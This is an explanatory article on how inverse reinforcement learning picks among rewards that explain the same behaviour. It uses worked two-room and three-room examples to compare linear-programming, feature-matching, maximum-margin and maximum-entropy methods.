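# How inverse reinforcement learning chooses among rewards that explain the same behaviour

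## Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes down a reward (a number for how good each situation is) and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour is recorded; many authors write "expert".

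People usually infer rewards from behaviour because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. They could drive competently but doubted that they could weight each of these correctly. Economists instead use estimated rewards to predict the effects of policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers estimated Danish consumers' preferences over cars and used them to predict the effect of car taxes with little precedent in Danish history. The largest published application they know of fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps.

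The data do not determine a single reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal, and the set is large. It includes the reward that is zero everywhere. A reward like this, which fits the behaviour but carries no information about it, is called degenerate. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing the problem first.

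### Two rooms

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P_a(s, s'). The next state depends only on the current state and action, and P_a(s, s') is the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards from that state onward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

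A building has two rooms, A and B. Each room has a "stay" button, which keeps the occupant there, and a "move" button, which takes them to the other room. The buttons never fail. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. The demonstrator presses "move" 80% of the time in A and "stay" 80% of the time in B, and otherwise presses the other button. The demonstrator seems to prefer B and sometimes press the wrong button by mistake. A simpler case to start with is a demonstrator who always presses "move" in A and "stay" in B.

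### When a reward fits

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and give the name a1 to whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. Ng and Russell proved that a1 is optimal everywhere exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0.

Here R is a column with one reward per state, P_a1 and P_a are tables of transition probabilities with one row per state, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality has to hold in every row.

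Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the inverse in the middle as the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …. Row s of P_a1^t gives the probability of being in each state t steps after starting from s, so row s of the sum gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Multiplying the sum by R gives V, the value of each state to someone who copies the demonstrator for ever.

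The factor on the left compares where two actions lead. Row s of (P_a1 − P_a)V is the average value of the next state after a1, minus the average value of the next state after a. The current state's reward cancels because the demonstrator collects R(s) whichever action they take. The condition is therefore that departing from a1 for one step and then returning to it never gains anything. By Bellman's optimality principle, a policy that no such one-step departure can improve is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the same condition for an arbitrary policy, with P_π in place of P_a1, which avoids relabelling the actions. Both forms are lists of linear inequalities in R, so Ng and Russell could search the solutions with a linear program.

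For the tidy demonstrator, both rows of P_a1 are (0, 1), because from either room the next room is B. Both rows of the alternative are (1, 0). Someone who copies the demonstrator from B collects R(B) for ever, which is worth R(B)(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2R(B). From A they collect R(A) once and then live in B, which is worth R(A) + 0.5 × 2R(B) = R(A) + R(B). Both rows of the condition reduce to

V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0.

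A state reward fits the behaviour exactly when R(B) ≥ R(A). For example, (R(A), R(B)) can be (0, 1), (−1000, 3), (0, 0.001) or (7, 7). This condition does not depend on the discount factor γ. Amin and Singh use the same pair of buttons to test which of two states an agent prefers, and their test works for any γ.

If every state has the same reward c, as in the pair (7, 7), then every state is worth c/(1 − γ), no action leads anywhere better than any other, and the left-hand side of the condition is zero in every row. R = 0 is the case c = 0. A constant reward therefore satisfies the condition for every policy in every Markov decision process, so no record of behaviour, however long, can rule it out. Nonzero constants always fit when γ is below 1, so Komanduru and Honorio are mistaken when they describe a class of problems in which no nonzero reward fits the demonstrator. In some problems,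 though, only constants fit. If a demonstrator presses "stay" in both rooms, for example, staying in A requires R(A) ≥ R(B) and staying in B requires the reverse, so the two rewards must be equal.

Constant rewards fit the behaviour because the condition R(B) ≥ R(A) allows ties. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses a demonstrator who takes every optimal action with some positive probability. If such a demonstrator never presses "stay" in A, that is evidence that "stay" is strictly worse there. The condition then becomes R(B) > R(A), which rules out constant rewards but still leaves infinitely many others.

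Ties also matter for the original demonstrator, who presses the other button 20% of the time. An optimal policy mixes two actions only when they are equally good, which in the two rooms requires R(A) = R(B). If we assume the demonstrator is exactly optimal, we must therefore conclude that they are indifferent between A and B, despite their visible preference for B. Rawat and Rust make the general point that a single action is usually best in each state, so a mixed policy cannot in general be optimal. Explaining the 80% requires a different behavioural model, that is, a different assumed link between reward and policy.

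### Where the freedom comes from

Besides uninformative rewards, the set includes rewards that differ only in scale, which are the least troubling. Multiplying R by a positive number leaves every optimal policy unchanged, just as it makes no difference whether someone counts their income in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh point out that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to identical behaviour in any environment with those four states, so telling them apart gains nothing. For the same reason, Arora and Doshi advise against scoring a learned reward by its numerical distance from the true one. They prefer to compare the policies the two rewards produce and measure how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward.

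Reward can also shift between now and later. When the reward depends on the action as well as the state, choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward, where E averages over the next state s'. This is potential shaping. On a trajectory through s0, s1, s2 and so on, the discounted additions are Φ(s0) − γΦ(s1), then γΦ(s1) − γ²Φ(s2), and everything cancels except Φ(s0). Every policy gains the same amount from the same starting point, so none overtakes another. In the two rooms, start from the zero reward and set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1:

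| Room | Button | Next room | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 |
| A | move | B | −0.5 |
| B | stay | B | 0.5 |
| B | move | A | 1 |

Every policy that starts in A earns exactly 0 in total, and every policy that starts in B earns exactly 1, even though the table seems to describe real preferences, with a penalty for entering B and positive rewards for staying there and for leaving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward trivial if all policies do equally well under it. Constant rewards are the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

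Scaling and shaping a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves this, and also shows that any other change to the reward can change the optimal policy in some environment. But a demonstrator acts in one particular environment, where many more changes leave the optimal policy intact. Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. Each state is assigned any value Ψ(s). The demonstrator's actions then receive a reward of exactly Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s')], and every other action receives less than the same expression computed for that action. Every reward that makes the demonstrator's actions, and only those, optimal can be constructed this way.

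This extra freedom matters more than a change of units. Amin and Singh draw a maze in which an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at a second square y, which the agent passes through whenever that adds no steps. Both reward functions produce the same policy in this maze, but they can produce different policies if the walls are moved. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is usually tolerable for someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. It can be a problem for transfer, which means planning with the reward in an environment with different dynamics or constraints.

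Rewards are even less constrained in states the demonstrator never visits, but they are not always completely free. If the building had a third room, C, that no button led to, R(C) could take any value. If the demonstrator starts in B and stays there, the record contains no visit to A, but R(A) still cannot exceed R(B), because the demonstrator would then do better by pressing "move". R(A) can take any value up to that limit. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that rewards in reachable but unvisited states can vary widely, as long as leaving the demonstrator's path does not become worthwhile.

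### Matching features instead

Abbeel and Ng found that a learner can perform as well as the demonstrator without recovering the right reward, at the price of one assumption. They suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car, and w is an unknown list of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of those features along its trajectories:

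μ(π) = E[φ(s0) + γφ(s1) + γ²φ(s2) + …].

Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value for any weights.

An approximate match is nearly as good. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two values differ by at most ε times the length of w, which is at most 1. The learner therefore comes within ε of the demonstrator for every permitted w, including the true one, so nobody has to know which w is true. The argument doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal, so it also covers sloppy demonstrators. But it does depend on the features, and Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes something they miss, the learner's shortfall can grow in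 proportion to the largest resulting error in the reward.

Their algorithm alternates between guessing reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator an advantage above ε. They tested it on five driving styles in a motorway simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the demonstrator and the learned policy both spent about 60% of the time in the right-hand lane and almost never crashed. The match was looser for the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit other cars. The demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32% there.

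The learned weights are less trustworthy than the learned driving. In the fifth style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, yet the weight on collisions was slightly positive, so the learned reward mildly favoured crashing. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) objects that this still leaves two ambiguities: one policy can be optimal for many rewards, and many policies can have the same feature expectations. The second ambiguity appears as soon as the demonstrator is imperfect, as the two rooms show. If the only feature is 1 in B and 0 in A, and the demonstrator starts in A, the highest possible discounted total is 1, which requires moving at once and never leaving B. The 80% demonstrator is in B with probability 0.8 at every step after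 the start, so their expected total is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.8. Someone who never leaves B, but presses "move" in A with probability 2/3 at each step, also averages 0.8. So does someone who makes one random choice at the start, going to B for good with probability 0.8 and staying in A for good otherwise.

The demonstrator wanders between the rooms indefinitely, the second person always ends up settled in B, and the third spends a fifth of their runs stuck in A. All three do equally well if only time in B counts. A small penalty for each change of room would make the demonstrator do worse than the other two, but the feature does not record changes of room. Abbeel and Ng suggested that a designer could inspect the candidate policies and pick an acceptable one, or that the learner could mix the policies to match the demonstrator's totals. Ziebart and colleagues noted that many different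 mixtures match those totals.

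## Choosing the reward that separates the demonstrator most from alternatives

Constant rewards fit any behaviour because they make every action as good as the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Intuitively, if someone walks past three cafés to reach a fourth, a reward that rates the fourth much higher explains the walk, while one that rates all four equally only permits it.

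A wide margin also protects against errors in the model of the environment. A learner usually estimates transition probabilities from data, and a reward that only just makes the demonstrator optimal under those estimates may not do so in the real environment. Let β be the widest margin that a reward can achieve in every state at once when its absolute values sum to 1. Komanduru and Honorio showed that if the estimation error in every coefficient of the optimality condition is at most β/2, their margin method returns a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal in the real environment too. The amount of data that guarantees this grows with 1/β², so narrower margins need more data and a margin of zero would need infinite data.

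### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell measured the margin state by state. The gap in each state is the amount by which the demonstrator's action beats the best alternative in their optimality condition. Their program adds up these gaps and subtracts a penalty on the size of the reward:

maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R]_s − λ‖R‖₁,

where a ranges over the actions other than a1, ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rewards and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. R must satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may exceed R_max in absolute value. Without this bound, anyone could widen the gaps by multiplying R by a larger number. The penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states.

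In the two rooms, the tidy demonstrator always presses "move" in A and "stay" in B, and the gap is R(B) − R(A) in both rooms. The program therefore maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

Raising R(B) by one unit above zero adds 2 to the gaps and costs λ. So does lowering R(A) by one unit below zero. The solution, written as (R(A), R(B)), depends on the settings as follows:

| Permitted rewards | λ below 2 | λ above 2 |
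|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0 to 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| any number | no maximum | (0, 0) |

With a heavy penalty, the program returns R = 0, the degenerate reward it was meant to avoid. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that every such problem has a threshold for λ, at or above which R = 0 is a solution. They suggest searching for a λ just below the threshold to get the simplest nonzero reward. They also note that R_max only sets the scale, so users can pick any positive number. This holds for a symmetric bound, but if the designer rules out negative rewards, room A becomes neutral instead of bad, although the behaviour is the same. The change does no harm in the two rooms, because (−1, 1) and (0, 1) differ only by scale and an added constant.

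Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. Given the complete optimal policy, the program ran in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random reward would score about 0. The two rewards had the same optimal action in 94% of states. The constraints force the supplied policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6% are probably states where two or more actions tie for best. Ties can remain because the program maximises the sum of the gaps, so a large gap in one state can make up for a gap of zero in another.

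Komanduru and Honorio's version excludes R = 0 by requiring a gap of at least 1 in every state, so it needs no bound or choice of λ. It then minimises ‖R‖₁. More than one reward can still reach the minimum. In the two rooms, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5) all meet the requirement with the same minimal ‖R‖₁.

### A margin over policies found so far

Ng and Russell's program needs the demonstrator's action in every state. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs only the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E, estimated from recorded trajectories, and it measures the margin between whole policies. It keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximise the demonstrator's smallest lead over the listed policies. This lead, t, is the largest number for which w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every listed policy j. If t is at most ε, the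 algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the best policy for the new weights to the list and starts another round.

Finding the weights is a quadratic program, because the limit on the length of w involves squares. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, does the same calculation to find the widest gap between two sets of points. Here the first set is a single point, the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the second contains the feature expectations of the policies found so far. With k features, the algorithm stops after O(k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))) rounds. Abbeel and Ng also gave a version that replaces the quadratic program with a simple geometric projection, which converged slightly faster in their tests on a 128 × 128 grid.

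The margin helps the search find new policies, but it is zero by the time the search succeeds. Suppose each of the two rooms has its own feature, so that a policy's feature expectations are its discounted time in A and in B, and every run starts in A. The tidy demonstrator's totals are (1, 1). If the first policy on the list stays in A for ever, its totals are (2, 0). The weights that best separate the two are proportional to (−1, 1), and the margin t is about 1.41. The best policy for these weights goes to B and stays there, which matches the demonstrator exactly. In the next round t is 0 and the algorithm stops. Any weights that rate B at least as highly as A are then equally good solutions to the quadratic program, including w = 0.

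When the demonstrator presses the wrong button 20% of the time, the method can't even recover which state they prefer. Their totals are (1.2, 0.8). The first round again gives weights proportional to (−1, 1), and the second policy again settles in B. The demonstrator spends more time in B than the first policy but less than the second. Weights that favour B therefore give the second policy a higher total reward than the demonstrator, and weights that favour A do the same for the first policy. The highest possible t is 0, and only equal weights achieve it, so the reward is constant. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an imperfect demonstrator can make this optimisation return w = 0 and t = 0.

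Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds here because it concerns performance, and a mixture of the two policies matches the demonstrator's totals. The failure matters only when the goal is to recover the reward.

### Maximum Margin Planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted a reward that a robot could use on new terrain. In mobile robotics, a perception system describes each patch of ground, and a planner finds the lowest-cost route across the terrain, where a cost is a negative reward. Engineers usually set the costs by hand and adjust them until the robot behaves as intended. Ratliff and colleagues instead learned the costs from example routes on several maps, each with its own start and goal, using one set of weights w for all the maps.

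Their margin is not the same for every alternative. A route that strays from the demonstration by a few metres may be nearly as good, while one that drives through a building should look much worse. They therefore define a loss L(p), which measures how far a route p differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the map cells on p that the demonstrator did not visit. The demonstration has to beat each route by at least that route's loss. In its simplest form, the method solves a quadratic program:

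minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (the average of ζ_i over the maps),

subject to w·f_i(demonstration) + ζ_i ≥ w·f_i(p) + L_i(p) for every route p on map i.

Here f_i(p) is the total of each feature along the route. The slack variable ζ_i is the largest amount by which map i misses its required margin, and C sets how heavily misses are penalized. Ng and Russell fix the size of the reward and widen the margin, whereas this program fixes the margin and finds the smallest weights that achieve it. Ratliff and colleagues also allow the slack to be squared, and they weight the examples to adjust for routes of different lengths.

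A general-purpose solver struggles with this program on large maps, so they used the subgradient method, an extension of gradient descent to functions with kinks. Each round has three parts. First, the method adds the loss to the current rewards, which makes routes far from the demonstration look better than they are. Then an ordinary planner finds the best route p_i on each map under these inflated rewards. Finally, the method compares the features of that route with those of the demonstration and updates the weights:

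w ← w − α(w + C × average of [f_i(p_i) − f_i(demonstration)]),

where α is the step size. If the planner's route crosses more grass than the demonstration, the weight on grass falls. If the demonstration wins even against inflated rivals, it should win comfortably once the method removes the inflation. The only demanding step is planning, for which fast algorithms already exist.

In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues used laser scans of an area taken from a helicopter. They computed features such as elevation, reflectivity and local shape for each map cell, trained on example routes drawn by a teacher, and tested the learned costs on a region held out from training. The learned routes often matched the teacher's, and where they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

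Two alternatives to Maximum Margin Planning did worse. The first, a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step, was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes were poor. Small errors add up over a route, and even at 85% accuracy, ten steps in a row would all be right only about 20% of the time if errors were independent. In the second, a trainer who had already seen the cost maps from Maximum Margin Planning labelled regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting maps looked right but led to significantly worse routes. Both comparisons used the loss that Maximum Margin Planning is built to reduce, which gives it some advantage. Even so, the second comparison shows that a reward can look sensible to a person and still produce the wrong behaviour.

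### Demonstrators who contradict themselves

Ziebart and colleagues argued that Maximum Margin Planning has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They said this happens often, because people make mistakes and planners leave out things that people respond to. For example, a driver who avoids a street because of roadworks seems inconsistent if the planner's map does not show the roadworks. Ziebart and colleagues later found that their own method predicted taxi routes better than Maximum Margin Planning did.

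Without slack, the program can have no solution even when the demonstrator faces only one choice. Suppose a demonstrator in room A goes to B in 80 of 100 runs and stays in A in the other 20, and the loss for choosing differently from the demonstration is 1. The 80 runs require w_B − w_A ≥ 1 and the 20 runs require w_A − w_B ≥ 1, which cannot both hold.

With slack variables and a large C, the program returns w_B − w_A = 1, which correctly favours B where Abbeel and Ng's method returned a constant. But it would return the same answer if the demonstrator had chosen B in all 100 runs, or in only 51 of them once C exceeds 25. The minority choices add to the total slack without changing the reward, so the reward does not reflect how consistent the preference was. If the slack is squared, the difference approaches 0.6 for the 80% demonstrator and 0.02 for the 51% demonstrator as C grows. Slack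 variables prevent the collapse to zero, but they are not based on a model of mistakes, and the apparent strength of the preference depends on how the designer chose to penalise violations.

The soft margin remains in use. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a version with a separate slack variable for each state and action, and lists imperfect demonstrations among its limitations. Arora and Doshi describe LEARCH ("learn to search"), a successor to Maximum Margin Planning that includes a mechanism for demonstrations that are suboptimal or that the planner could not reproduce.

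Sometimes the contradiction happens because the demonstrator's goal changes. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent on a 48 × 48 grid that sought one reward at a time. When it reached the reward, another appeared elsewhere. Ng and Russell's program is likely to return R = 0 for such a record, because no fixed reward explains all of it. When Zhu and colleagues split the 2,022 actions at the 48 changes of goal and fitted each part separately, the highest recovered reward was in the right place every time, and 94% of the agent's actions matched the predictions. They gave the method the time of each change, which a researcher watching an animal would have to infer.

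### A wide margin is a convention

Maximizing the margin can select the wrong reward even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. For example, a building might have three rooms, A, B and C, with buttons in every room that lead to any of the three. The demonstrator always presses the button for B. Their true rewards are 0.9 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, so A is nearly as good as B, and C is much worse.

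With rewards between −1 and 1, Ng and Russell's program gives B a reward of 1 for any λ below 3. It gives both A and C a reward of −1 if λ is below 1.5, and 0 if λ is between 1.5 and 3. The demonstrator never chose between A and C, so the behaviour contains no evidence that they are equally good. They tie because the program measures the gap to the best alternative, and that gap is widest when all the alternatives are equally bad. If someone then locks room B, the learned reward gives a planner no basis for choosing A over C, while the demonstrator would go straight to A.

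The true reward also fits the behaviour, but its margin is only 0.1 in each room, so the program doesn't choose it. People's second choices are often nearly as good as their first, and observing a choice doesn't imply a large gap between them. Ng and Russell called their criteria "natural heuristics", and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices made to get a unique solution. Arora and Doshi say that margin methods bias the learned reward. Ratliff and colleagues avoid the problem by aiming only to reproduce behaviour, and say that their method makes no assumption about whether a real reward exists.

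Some recent methods add evidence by measuring the margin against behaviour known to be bad. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) maximises the gap between the demonstrator and a suboptimal policy. In its experiments, a few suboptimal trajectories were enough to recover a non-degenerate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the same idea to several imperfect demonstrators, comparing them with a baseline policy that the designer knows or assumes to be much worse.

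Knowing that the baseline is worse than the demonstrator is informative, but maximising the gap between them exaggerates the difference. In the three rooms, if the baseline always goes to C, maximising the gap sets R(C) to −1 and leaves R(A) free to take any permitted value, so A correctly ranks at least as high as C. A baseline that always goes to A is only slightly worse than the demonstrator, but maximising the gap sets R(A) to −1, so A ranks no higher than C.

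## Maximum entropy as the choice of the least committed behaviour

Maximising the margin adds preferences that the demonstrator never showed, such as an equal dislike of every room except B. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to add as little as possible. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's feature expectations match the demonstrator's, and they chose the most random of the many behaviours that meet it, a choice that also yields the reward.

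Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, explain the idea with a driver who covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver circles the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges on one trip, then avoids interstates and bridges on all the others. But the totals give no reason to believe this. Predicting that the miles and bridges are spread over many trips matches the totals just as well and assumes less.

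### Jaynes's principle

The entropy of a probability distribution P measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) log P(i).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few averages should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that matches those averages.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, defended maximum entropy with a counting argument. An experiment repeated M times can produce many sequences of results that match the known averages. The outcome frequencies shared by the most sequences are those with the highest entropy, H. When M is large, roughly exp(M(H − H')) times as many sequences have these frequencies as have any given set of frequencies with a lower entropy H'.

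Another defence treats prediction as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities, and an adversary then picks the true distribution from those with the known averages. The forecaster's loss is −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that announcing the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected loss in this game.

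Neither argument shows that real frequencies will have maximum entropy. Jaynes noted that an experiment may obey constraints the observer doesn't know about, in which case the predictions will keep failing. He thought the principle was most useful then, because the failures are a clue to the missing constraint. Around 1900, for example, a maximum-entropy calculation in physics gave the wrong heat capacities, and the missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels. In inverse reinforcement learning, the missing constraint corresponds to a feature the designer left out.

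### Where the reward comes from

Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to whole trajectories, or paths. Let f_ζ be the list of feature totals along a path ζ, such as its miles of interstate, and let f̃ be the average of those totals over the demonstrated paths. Suppose that every action has a certain outcome, so that choosing actions amounts to choosing a path. (For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had only an approximation, which later work on causal entropy replaced.) The problem is then to

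maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

There is no reward in this problem. To solve it, attach a Lagrange multiplier θ_k to the constraint on each feature k, and another multiplier μ to the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + μ = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ).

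The partition function Z(θ) sums over all paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Entropy is concave and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the maximum.

The multipliers θ are the reward weights. Each θ_k is the rate at which the highest possible entropy falls as the required average of feature k rises. If the reward of a path ζ is θ·f_ζ, paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7.

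The entropy therefore measures how spread out the behaviour is, not uncertainty about the reward. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as finding "a most non-committal reward function". This phrase is easy to misread, because the method returns a single θ, which can express very strong preferences, rather than a distribution over rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) states more precisely that the principle selects a policy, and the feature-matching constraint then yields the reward implicitly.

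Interpreting θ as what the demonstrator wants requires the further assumption that the demonstrator actually chooses paths with probability proportional to exp(reward). Roboticists call this model Boltzmann rationality. Under it, a demonstrator makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

Someone who starts from this behavioural model and fits θ by maximum likelihood gets the same answer as someone who maximises entropy. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is

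L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ),

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the observed feature totals minus the totals that the model expects. The gradient is zero exactly when the features match. L is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. If the model drives more interstate miles than the taxi drivers did, the weight on interstates falls. Maximum Margin Planning has a similar update, but it compares the demonstration with a single best route, while this one compares it with an average over all routes. Once the features match, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies.

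### What happens to the zero reward

If θ = 0, every path has the same probability. The zero reward fits any behaviour if the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, but here it fits only a demonstrator whose feature totals match those of choosing paths at random. This is an improvement, although adding a constant to the reward of every path still leaves the probabilities unchanged, as do some less obvious changes.

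The weights also reflect how consistent a preference is. For the demonstrator who chose B over A in 80 of 100 runs, a model with one feature, equal to 1 for going to B, must satisfy e^θ/(1 + e^θ) = 0.8, so θ = log 4, or about 1.39. If the demonstrator had chosen B in only 51 runs, θ would be about 0.04. Maximum Margin Planning could return the same reward in both cases.

If the demonstrator goes to B in all 100 runs, no finite θ matches that frequency, because any finite weight leaves some probability of staying. Gradient ascent then increases θ without limit. In their taxi work, Ziebart and colleagues subtracted a penalty on large weights, which keeps θ finite and no longer requires an exact match.

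The principle also picks a single behaviour where feature matching left several. Over ten steps with no discounting, the 80% demonstrator and the person who chose a room once at the start both spend an average of eight steps in B. The first behaviour has an entropy of 5.0 and the second 0.5, in natural logarithms. The first is the maximum-entropy solution, because exp(θ × steps in B) splits into ten factors, one for each step. If the demonstrator had been the person who chose once, the method would have wrongly given the same answer. Adding a feature for changes of room would correct the error.

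### Three paths

A small example shows the calculation in full. There are three paths, with feature totals of 0, 1 and 2, and the demonstrator's average is 1.5. Writing x for e^θ, the matching condition is

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5,

which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x ≈ 2.303, so θ ≈ 0.834. The three probabilities are 1/Z, x/Z and x²/Z, with Z ≈ 8.61.

Other distributions have the same average:

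| Path with total 0 | Path with total 1 | Path with total 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The demonstrator never takes the first path under the distribution in the second row, and never takes the middle path under the one in the third row. An average of 1.5 doesn't justify either assumption.

Jaynes's counting argument is easy to check here. In 100 trips, 12 on the first path, 26 on the second and 62 on the third give an average of exactly 1.5. Splitting the trips equally between the second and third paths gives the same average, but the 12-26-62 split can happen in about 150 million times as many orders.

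In the forecasting game, a forecaster who announces the maximum-entropy distribution has a loss of −log P(ζ), which equals log Z minus 0.834 times the path's feature total. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average total, and is 0.90 for every true distribution with an average of 1.5. A forecaster who announces (0, 0.5, 0.5) has an expected loss of only 0.69 if that is the true distribution, but an infinite expected loss if the demonstrator has any chance of taking the first path.

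If the demonstrator never takes the first path, the model will still assign it a probability of 12% no matter how many trips the learner records, because the average stays at 1.5. The remedy Jaynes described is to notice the persistent error and look for the missing feature.

### The backward and forward passes

A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected feature totals in two sweeps. The version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* is easier to follow. Let r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) be the reward for taking road a from junction s to junction s'.

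The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1, with Z = 0 everywhere else. It then repeatedly computes

Z(s) = Σ_a exp(r(s, a)) Z(s').

After enough rounds, Z(s) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination. The probability of taking road a at s is that road's share of the sum, exp(r(s, a)) Z(s') / Z(s).

The forward pass starts with one visit at the origin and sends it along the roads according to these probabilities. Adding up the flow on each road gives the expected number of times the driver uses it. The learner multiplies these counts by each road's features to get the expected feature totals, then subtracts those from f̃ to get the gradient. It takes a step in θ and repeats both passes.

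Ziebart and colleagues used an example with three routes from A to B to show how this differs from an earlier behavioural model. Two roads leave A. One is route 3, which runs directly to B. The other leads to a fork, where routes 1 and 2 separate and run on to B. All three routes have the same total reward, and for simplicity every road has a reward of 0. The backward pass gives Z = 1 at B, Z = 2 at the fork and Z = 3 at A. A driver at A therefore heads for the fork with probability 2/3 and then takes each branch with probability 1/2, so each route has a probability of 1/3.

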